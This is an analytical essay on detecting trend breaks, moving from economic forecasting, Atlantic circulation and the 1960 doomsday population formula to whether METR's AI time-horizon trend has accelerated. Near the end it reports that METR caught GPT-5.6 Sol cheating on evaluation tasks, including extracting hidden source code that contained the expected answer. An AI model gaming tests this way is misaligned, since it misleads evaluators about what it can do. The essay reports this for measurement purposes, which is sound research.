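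Acting on one error can also make forecasts worse, because a forecaster who mistakes an outlier for a new slope projects the mistake further into the future with every step. In the simulations, the harm was small but had not disappeared after four observations. Castle and colleagues recommend waiting for the second error in most cases.

Waiting also lets forecast errors build up, which can be hard to see in growth rates. If growth averages 2% a year and the forecast is 1.6%, each year's error looks trivial, but Castle, Hendry and Miller point out that the forecast level is 2% too low after five years. Castle, Doornik and Hendry ran their tests on the price level partly because a lasting error in growth accumulates there.

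### Forecasting a break before it happens

Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, give six conditions that must all hold for a forecaster to predict a break. The break must have causes that precede it. Information about those causes must exist, and the forecaster must have it when she makes the forecast. Her model must include that information, she needs a workable way of choosing the model, and the resulting forecast must be accurate enough to use.

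The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami shows how these conditions can fail separately. Nobody had information that would have predicted the undersea earthquake that caused it. After the earthquake, instruments could have measured the wave and given distant coasts a warning, but the Indian Ocean lacked the instruments that the Pacific had, so the third condition failed. Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, risky mortgages and heavy borrowing were visible, but large loans that banks kept off their balance sheets became known only later. The collapse of Lehman Brothers also depended on a policy decision that could have gone the other way.

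A forecast that people trust can also prevent the break it predicts. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry compare this to a driver who has her brakes repaired, later stops safely in an emergency, and does not fault the garage for predicting an accident that never happened.

They add that if a forecaster explains one variable by another in a simple linear relation, a sudden shift in the first requires a sudden shift in the second, which she must then predict. With a threshold, a gradual change can have a sudden effect, as when soil that fills gradually abruptly changes the size of floods. Statistical threshold models use this property, but they rely on regime changes that have already occurred. The researchers reported no clear success in predicting an economic break before it occurred. The conditions for prediction are easier to meet in hydrology, because a field survey can supply the missing information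 before the threshold is first crossed.

#### Early-warning signs in the Atlantic

As a system approaches some kinds of threshold, it recovers more slowly from disturbances, which is called *critical slowing down*. In a simple linear model, noise of strength σ keeps pushing a quantity away from its resting value, and the quantity returns at a rate λ. Its variance is σ²/(2λ), and the correlation between values a time Δ apart is e^(−λΔ). If the system becomes less stable, λ falls towards zero, so the fluctuations grow and each value resembles the previous one more closely. In principle, scientists can measure these effects before the average changes.

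Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen used these signs in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023). This circulation carries warm surface water north through the Atlantic and returns cold water south at depth. Continuous direct measurements across the ocean began only in 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a stand-in. They assumed a particular equation for the approach to a tipping point and a driver that moves steadily towards it. They estimated from the growth in variance and correlation that the circulation would collapse around 2057, with a 95% interval from 2025 to 2095.

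In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024), Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues objected that the extrapolation depends on assumptions about the equation and the driver that the record cannot confirm, and that one patch of sea surface may not represent the whole circulation well. Ships also measured far less of the ocean in the 19th century than later, and the methods used to fill the gaps can alter the variance and correlation. When the researchers varied these choices, the estimated date ranged from 2050 to 8065.

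The reply's criticism of the predicted date is persuasive. The published 70-year interval covered only the uncertainty within one model, as the ±4.4σ did for the straight line, and the choice of model and data mattered far more. The reply does not show that the circulation is safe, and a loss of stability would be worrying even without a predicted date.

Critical slowing down also accompanies only some thresholds. In the bucket that Struthers and Sivapalan simulated, water above field capacity drains with a response time of 100 hours however full the bucket is. Its recovery does not slow as it nears the threshold, so an analyst looking for this signal would not find it.

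### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. As the historian Alan MacEachern recounts in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), they argued that people, unlike other animals, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might solve its problems better and grow faster.

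In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the population *N*, so that d*N*/d*t* = *aN*². The solution is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Their slightly more general formula, fitted to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *t* is the year. The fraction 0.87 of a year points to mid-November, and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). Under this formula, each doubling takes about half the time that remains.

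The typical deviation from the 24 estimates was about 7%, over a period in which population grew more than tenfold. The three authors also calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the data of his own time. They gave their own date a margin of 5.5 years either way. That margin describes how well the data locate the end of a hyperbola if population follows one, but the form of the curve was less certain than the margin suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of the model, notes that a date near 2100 with a different exponent also fits reasonably well.

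In 1962 the demographer Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). But population was still ahead of the forecast when Umpleby checked it in *Science* in 1987, in "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds it still ahead in 1994, halfway to the forecast date, while MacEachern dates the start of the shortfall to around 1993. For the start of 2024 the formula gives about 63 billion people, while the United Nations estimate is about 8.2 billion.

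Falling fertility broke the trend, and the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The break began long before it appeared in the population total. Annual growth peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to a report cited by IBTimes UK. The formula implies growth of only about 1.5% for that year, so the population was growing faster than predicted. The formula's implied rate reached 2.3% in 1984, and actual growth had fallen below it by then at the latest. But the lead built up earlier kept the total on or above the curve for roughly another decade. Umpleby found the population ahead of the formula's prediction 24 years after the growth rate had peaked.

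Critics could argue without new data that the hyperbola had to fail at some point, because a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. Under the formula, however, the doubling time falls below nine months only in the last 18 months before the population becomes infinite. The argument proved that a break would come, but it did not rule out the curve continuing until the spring of 2025.

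## Has the trend in AI capability already changed slope?

METR first suspected in its 2025 paper that time horizons had grown faster since 2024. It had only a handful of models from that period, too few to be confident that the slope had changed. By late 2026, nearly three years of results were available to test the suspicion.

### METR's doubling times

METR gives each AI model a suite of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how often it succeeds. For each model it then fits the curve

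*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A straight line through the logarithms of *h*, plotted against release dates, gives the doubling time.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 of the models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for both suites. The last column gives the newer figures as growth per year.

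| Models included | Original suite | Enlarged suite | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not test the oldest models again, so the first row relies on their earlier values in both columns.

Doubling times get shorter as the window narrows to recent years. A change in slope would produce this pattern, because longer windows would mix slow early growth with fast recent growth. But the windows overlap, and the shortest one contains the fewest models. The doubling time also depends on which tasks are used. The most recent doubling time is 20 days shorter on the enlarged task suite, even though the two figures are based on mostly the same AI models. The capability estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate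 for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the fitted trend steeper.

METR's correction of March 2026 had the opposite effect, lengthening the estimated doubling time. It cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. At one doubling every 89 days, two years contain about eight doublings, so losing a third of one lengthens the doubling time by only about four days.

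GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the enlarged suite. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 35 months later. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have doubled five times by then and reached 112 minutes. METR measured Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, more than six times as long. Growth from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours takes 7.7 doublings, or one every four and a half months.

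Both measurements are uncertain. METR's range for GPT-4 is 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Extrapolating at the old rate from even the top of GPT-4's range gives only 3.7 hours, below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. If METR counts only the tasks it has kept private, its estimate for Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, still well above the forecast.

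In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. The 12-hour estimate came within weeks, for a model released two and a half months after the previous record holder. If the record had doubled every seven months, it would have risen from 5 hours to about 6.4 in those two and a half months.

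The change had looked much smaller half a year earlier. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, with no very large jumps.

#### How far to trust the slope

Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor raises or lowers the line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. To change the slope, an error has to grow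 or shrink with task length. ErnestScribbler notes that such an error could arise if METR's harder tasks went to stronger people, which the available data cannot test.

The time-horizon scale may also have exaggerated the speed-up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed this range after GPT-4. But this can't account for the growth since early 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, already had a horizon of 60 minutes. Opus 4.6, a year later, had a horizon 3.6 doublings longer, or about one doubling every three months, all in a range where Fithian found the scale close to regular.

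Recent accounts put the doubling time at about four months. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that figure for METR's plot before the November 2026 update. It also reports that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially in the update, by Kinniment and colleagues, which would mean the steeper slope has lasted.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

METR's windows start at dates that someone chose. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, instead compared how well different curves predict data that they were not fitted to. It used four measures of capability:

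- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- a mathematics index, which Epoch AI built from benchmarks ranging from school competitions to research problems;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which AI models write machine-learning code.

To put easy and hard tests on one scale for the mathematics index, Epoch AI assumed that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))), where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. It estimated θ, *a* and *b* from the models' right and wrong answers. The WeirdML index used a similar method, with adjustments for lucky guesses and for questions on which no model can reach 100%.

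Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the equations below, *y* is the capability score, *t* is time in years, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Equation | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | *y* = *a* + *bt* | One constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models and one for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet | At most one break, at a date the software picks |
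| Log-augmented linear | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Slight, continuing acceleration |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Acceleration that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Growth by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Infinite at a finite date |

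A *reasoning model* is a model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known example, o1-preview, in September 2024. The comparison uses the logarithms of METR's horizons, so the exponential curve there means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Epoch AI tested the curves by how well they forecast later models. For METR's data, it first fitted every curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured each curve's error on later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the record. The main criterion, fixed in advance, was the typical error over the following six months. To check whether the ranking depended on a few observations, Epoch AI removed observations one at a time, or in blocks covering 10% of the record. It also repeated the analysis with four ways of selecting the data, such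 as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Progress accelerated on the ECI, the METR horizon and the mathematics index, and this broadly held under all four ways of selecting the data. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best fit across the three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others, so the data contain both a jump in level and a change in slope.

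These results are better evidence than a good fit to the whole record, because extra parameters don't automatically help a curve predict new data. However, the reasoning split benefits from hindsight, because Epoch AI chose it after reasoning models had done well. Nobody could have drawn a line for reasoning models in early 2024. The three measures also cover many of the same AI models and focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes them natural targets for training, so progress may not have sped up as much in other fields.

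#### One break or continuing acceleration

Several of the other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. Six-month forecasts don't separate these curves well. Suppose one quantity doubles every four months, and another takes four months to double the first time and 10% less time for each later doubling. After six months, the second quantity is only about 3% larger than the first. After two years it is more than six times as large, and after 40 months its formula reaches infinity. A curve with a single break in 2024 and one that never stops accelerating can therefore do equally well in the test but give very different forecasts for 2028.

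#### The measure that did not accelerate

A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML V2, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Recent training has not focused on this kind of setting, which Epoch AI suggests may explain the steady pace. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily miss a change of slope. The result is a reason to doubt that all capabilities sped up together, but it is weak evidence that the WeirdML V2 trend itself stayed the same.

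### Why the causes are hard to separate

Epoch AI's label "reasoning model" covers several changes that developers made within a few months of each other. They used more *inference compute*, the calculations a model performs while answering. They expanded *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The models also began to produce *reasoning tokens*, the pieces of text in which they work through a problem.

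Suppose that an analyst tries to estimate the contribution of each change with

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c*₁*I* + *c*₂*R* + *c*₃*W*,

where *I*, *R* and *W* equal 1 for models with extra inference compute, more reinforcement learning and written reasoning, and 0 for the others. If every model has either all three or none, the data determine only the sum *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃. A total gain of 6 points fits equally well as 6, 0 and 0 or as 2, 2 and 2. More models of the same two types would not help. The analyst needs models that have one feature without the others, and these are hard to make because the features depend on each other. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long reasoning well, and long reasoning takes more inference compute.

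The date of the break is too uncertain to show what caused it. Independent analysts who let software choose the date for METR's series put the break around March or April 2024, about half a year before o1-preview. That would suggest an earlier cause than written reasoning, such as better training data or an early use of reinforcement learning. But when one of the analysts repeatedly removed a random fifth of the models and re-estimated the break, the middle 90% of the dates ranged from the start of 2023 to May 2024.

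Researchers can remove one of the three features by making a model answer without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (CoT, or chain of thought, is the written reasoning) describes such a test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. From data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that horizons measured this way could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for Astra is already 15 to 40 minutes, so at least some of the recent gains remain when written reasoning is unavailable. However, the estimate covers only one model, on a test it has nearly mastered, and it can't be used to tell whether reinforcement learning, a larger model or something else produced the gain.

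Forecasts depend on what caused the break. A developer that spends little on reinforcement learning can increase that spending much faster than its total budget grows, but only until reinforcement learning is a large share of the budget. If this increase caused the break, the slope could fall again when the increase ends. If a lasting improvement in training methods caused it, the slope would not have this reason to fall.

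### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, read METR's series very differently. They argue that the data support a levelling-off at least as well as exponential growth. To the 15 models that had set a record, they fitted an S-shaped curve,

*h*(*d*) = γ/(1 + e^(−(δ₁*d* + δ₂))),

where *d* is the release date and γ is the ceiling. Such a curve is steepest at its inflection, after which each month adds less than the one before. The fit placed the inflection at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

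They also propose a mechanism, in which two technologies multiply each other:

*h*(*d*) = γ₁ · *b*(*d*) · (1 + γ₂ · *r*(*d*)).

Here *b* is the ability of the underlying language model and *r* is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. Each follows its own S-curve. In the fitted model, *b* passed its inflection in November 2024 and *r* was projected to pass its inflection on 6 June 2026. On this account, larger models and more data drove the early growth. Their contribution was flattening when reasoning began to add to it, and the combined growth looked like a single exponential. The account implies that growth will level off as the contribution of reasoning flattens too, unless another breakthrough of similar size follows.

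#### What the fit measures

Ge and colleagues compare the curves by mean squared error in minutes. The simple S-curve scores 27, the two-wave model 204 and METR's exponential 340. All three scores are *in-sample*, meaning they measure errors on the same points used to fit the curves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that METR's analysis has the same weakness. They also concede that the comparison is unfair, because METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, not in minutes.

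Fitting by squared error in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the latest models. A 20-minute miss on a 3-hour horizon adds 400 to the total, while predicting zero for GPT-4, which had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on the original suite, would add only 29. The simple S-curve appears to miss GPT-4 almost completely. A curve with its inflection on 6 June 2025 and a ceiling of 206 minutes, drawn through the 173 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 seconds. The close fit to recent models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the typical error is about 5 minutes while METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone runs from 81 to 411 minutes.

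The simple S-curve also conflicts with the early record, in which METR's doubling times got shorter. The curve's growth rate, δ₁(1 − *h*/γ), falls from the start as *h* rises, so its doubling time can only get longer. The two-wave model avoids this problem because its growth can speed up when reasoning begins.

#### Comparing the ceiling with later measurements

At the inflection, the exponent in the formula is zero and *h* equals γ/2, so the ceiling, γ, is twice the horizon on that date. A straight line between METR's measurements from shortly before and after 6 June 2025 gives an estimate of that horizon. The second row of the table uses the same inflection date but takes its measurements from the enlarged suite, which gave higher values.

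| Suite | Before and after 6 June 2025 | Implied ceiling | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | o3, 94 minutes; Grok 4, 109 minutes | 3.4 hours | Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8 hours |
| Enlarged | o3, 121 minutes; GPT-5, 214 minutes | 5.4 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours |

The paper is dated 9 February 2026, but its data end with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and omit Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its tracker on 19 December 2025. The range for Opus 4.5 on the original suite, 1.8 to 21 hours, was too wide to refute the curve on its own. On 20 February, METR published an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, more than twice the curve's implied ceiling. The interval extends down to 5.3 hours, so measurement error could just barely reconcile this result with the curve, but only if 12 hours is a large overestimate. An inflection in June 2025 is now very unlikely.

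Ge and colleagues could reply that they never offered the curve as a forecast. They wrote that continued exponential growth is plausible and that they aimed to show how fragile such extrapolations are. METR's seven-month doubling trend also predicted a result far below that of Opus 4.6. Ge and colleagues could refit the S-curve with the new data, which would give a later inflection and a higher ceiling. But if the ceiling rises with every new record, the curve gives no useful warning of a slowdown.

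The two-wave model is a better defence. Its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and flattens only afterwards. If GPT-4's 5.4 minutes had kept doubling every 196 days, the horizon would have reached about 6 hours in June 2026. The reasoning wave would then be half complete, so if the first wave had nearly finished, the horizon could at most double again, to around 12 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours four months before June. This counts against the fitted numbers but does not clearly refute the model, because Opus 4.6 was measured on a suite that tends to give higher values.

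They could also attribute the extra growth to a third wave. Their theorem covers any number of waves, and they accept that new breakthroughs would keep growth going. They would then disagree with METR about how often breakthroughs will arrive, and we cannot determine that from the record of time horizons.

### A second speed-up since October 2025?

METR claims a more recent change in its report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers had access to internal company data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main conclusion is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR's range for this ratio is 1.3 to 3, which is wider than the interval from the benchmark index alone.

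Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in capability at Claude Mythos rather than a change in slope. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) That reading is hard to maintain because Anthropic's unreleased models continue along the steeper line. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that there are three of these models and that all of them score higher than any public model. Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9.

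The argument depends heavily on a few additional points, which outsiders cannot fully check because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR adds that the index, which covers easily verified tasks, may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. If METR also chose October 2025 because the line seemed to bend there, the interval is too narrow, for the same reason that a search over many dates needs stricter critical values. METR believes that most of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, a possible feedback that was absent from earlier parts of the trend.

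The ECI, which covers public models from all developers, shows a smaller change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150, a gain of 20 points in under 14 months, or about 18 a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. This is 24 points above GPT-5 after 15 months, or about 19 a year.

Those are averages between single models, and they depend heavily on the last one. Fable 5.2 scored above the trend for reasoning models released before GPT-6 Astra. Less than three weeks earlier, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had listed Gemini 4 Argon at 166, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. One high score could be an outlier, a jump or the start of a steeper slope. So far the public scores do not show that the pace has doubled. Anthropic may still have sped up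 as METR reports, since one company can move faster than the industry's frontier, and Anthropic's unreleased models do not appear in the ECI.

### Growth on real research tasks

The strongest doubts about the trend are about how it relates to actual work. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than such extrapolations predict.

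OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the success rates. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that AI agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. METR's formula for *p* can convert these figures into rough time horizons, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the representative task lengths for the two groups.

| Reliability | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
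|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

The calculation rests on only two pairs of percentages, and its 80% values lie far outside the range of tasks that OpenAI reported. Still, it suggests how Naam's observation and METR's trend can both be right. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks is several times shorter than on METR's suite, but it grew at a similar rate. Reliability improved much more slowly, because the agents gained more on long tasks than on short ones and still often failed at short ones. OpenAI's figures cannot show whether growth on these tasks also sped up in 2024, because they cover only seven months and begin two years later.

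## Is a bend in the trend a change in the AI systems or in the measuring scale?

A time horizon in minutes is estimated from a curve fitted to passes and failures, not measured directly. If the same improvement in ability moves the estimate more in some parts of the scale than in others, steady progress can look like a bend in the trend, and a real change of pace can be hidden.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

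METR first works out how long each task takes a skilled person. It usually pays several people to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is their average on a logarithmic scale. For the 29% of tasks without a valid measurement, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI system then attempts every task several times.

METR's formula for *p*, given in the previous section, means that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises:

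log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β(log *h* − log *t*).

The software searches for the *h* and β that make the recorded results most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, so *t* = *h*, the 50% time horizon.

The typical slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) implies that each doubling of task length on METR's original suite multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8 on average. A system with that slope and a one-hour horizon would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for most systems, because task length then predicts difficulty too poorly.

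The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. According to METR, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Because one curve is fitted to tasks of every length, results on tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon can affect it. shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its horizon was only 59 minutes, because it failed every task of two to four hours and this pulled the whole curve down. Passing more easy tasks can even lower the horizon. When METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's data so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its real failures on easy tasks had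 made the fitted curve shallower, so the curve crossed 50% at a longer task length.

### Why equal multiples can mean unequal gains

In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian dropped the assumption of a straight line. They reanalysed 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks with

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β · *f*(log₂ *t*),

where α is a system's ability and *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. The function *f* is the same for all systems. It can rise or stay level but never fall, and the data determine its shape. Apart from the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes already mentioned, it came out close to straight.

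The invented example below shows the effect on a system whose ability rises by one unit per period. In the third column, every doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty. In the fourth column, the four doublings between 2 and 32 minutes add only one unit in total.

| Period | Ability | Horizon, even scale | Horizon, flat stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 1 | 1 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
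| 2 | 2 | 4 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 3 | 3 | 8 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 4 | 4 | 16 minutes | 128 minutes |

In period 2, the horizon in the last column rises sixteenfold, although ability improved no faster than before. The horizon then goes back to doubling once per period, so the effect of the flat stretch looks like a jump in level. If several models were released while ability was crossing that stretch, the rise could look like a steeper slope instead.

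Nguyen and Fithian fitted a second model, in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty and repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. In METR's data, about 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with the 60% expected if attempts were independent.

To test the models, they divided the tasks into five groups, keeping similar tasks together, and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both new models were more accurate on all 12 measures than a straight-line model that had done better than METR's published method. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. The flat stretch is therefore well supported, but it hardly changes the estimates for the strongest recent systems.

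Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled the ability scores and plotted them against release date. The points almost reproduced METR's original chart, with a squared correlation of 0.996. METR's straight line can't follow the flat stretch, and it uses each system's results on every task, so its horizons are close to ability scores expressed in minutes. Any bend in METR's chart must therefore also appear in the ability scores, which makes the flat stretch a much less likely cause of the 2024 speed-up than it first seems. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their models do not use release dates.

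Difficulty may not keep rising evenly with human completion time for tasks longer than those measured so far. Without any change in the pace of progress, time horizons would shoot up over another stretch where longer tasks are barely harder, and stall where difficulty rises steeply. A method that assumes a straight line would not detect either kind of stretch.

On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gives a reason to expect difficulty to level off for a stretch as tasks get longer. A person debugging one failing test can't usefully divide the work, but a month-long software project can often be split into smaller pieces. If an AI system can manage each piece and keep good records, a project twice as long may be barely harder. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. A colleague of hers suggested measuring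 long tasks by how many days a large team would need, which would rise more slowly than the hours one person would need alone.

### Where the tasks run out

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. According to Planned Obsolescence, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. Once a system passes most of the longest tasks, its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, is near or beyond the end of the data, so estimating it means extrapolating from the curve's slope.

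The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the 2025 time-horizon paper, explains that errors at the long end barely affect the doubling time over many years, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. He adds that these errors could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, which his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out to him.

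Errors in the estimated task lengths probably exaggerate recent horizons, because the tasks rated longest are disproportionately ones whose length someone overestimated. To gauge the effect, METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how far the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR stresses that this estimate is very uncertain, partly because it is an extrapolation.

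Even the larger correction, a 40% cut to Opus 4.6's horizon, leaves most of the recent growth intact. It raises the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a year earlier, from 3.3 months to 4.2. Growth would return to one doubling every seven months only if METR had overstated Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of about 3.7. An expert's estimate for one task can easily be that wrong, but the estimates for all the long tasks would have to be wrong in the same direction.

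Adding longer tasks solves only part of the problem. METR's November update also included work that requires judgment. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. A suite with many tasks of this kind would give shorter horizons than one of programming problems with automatic checks. If METR changed the mixture over time, the trend could bend for that reason alone.

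#### How to score cheating

Some systems pass a task by exploiting a fault in the test. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with its usual software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts.

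| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule can change the figure by about as much as a year and a half of progress.

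The standard rule measures whether a system completes the task as instructed, which depends on its willingness to follow the rules as well as its skill. If each generation of models cheats more often than the last, this rule can flatten the trend even while skill grows at the same pace. Counting cheating as success would instead bend the trend upward. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

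METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but because the judgment relies partly on the trend, it can't also be evidence that the trend has continued.

### One model, two scores

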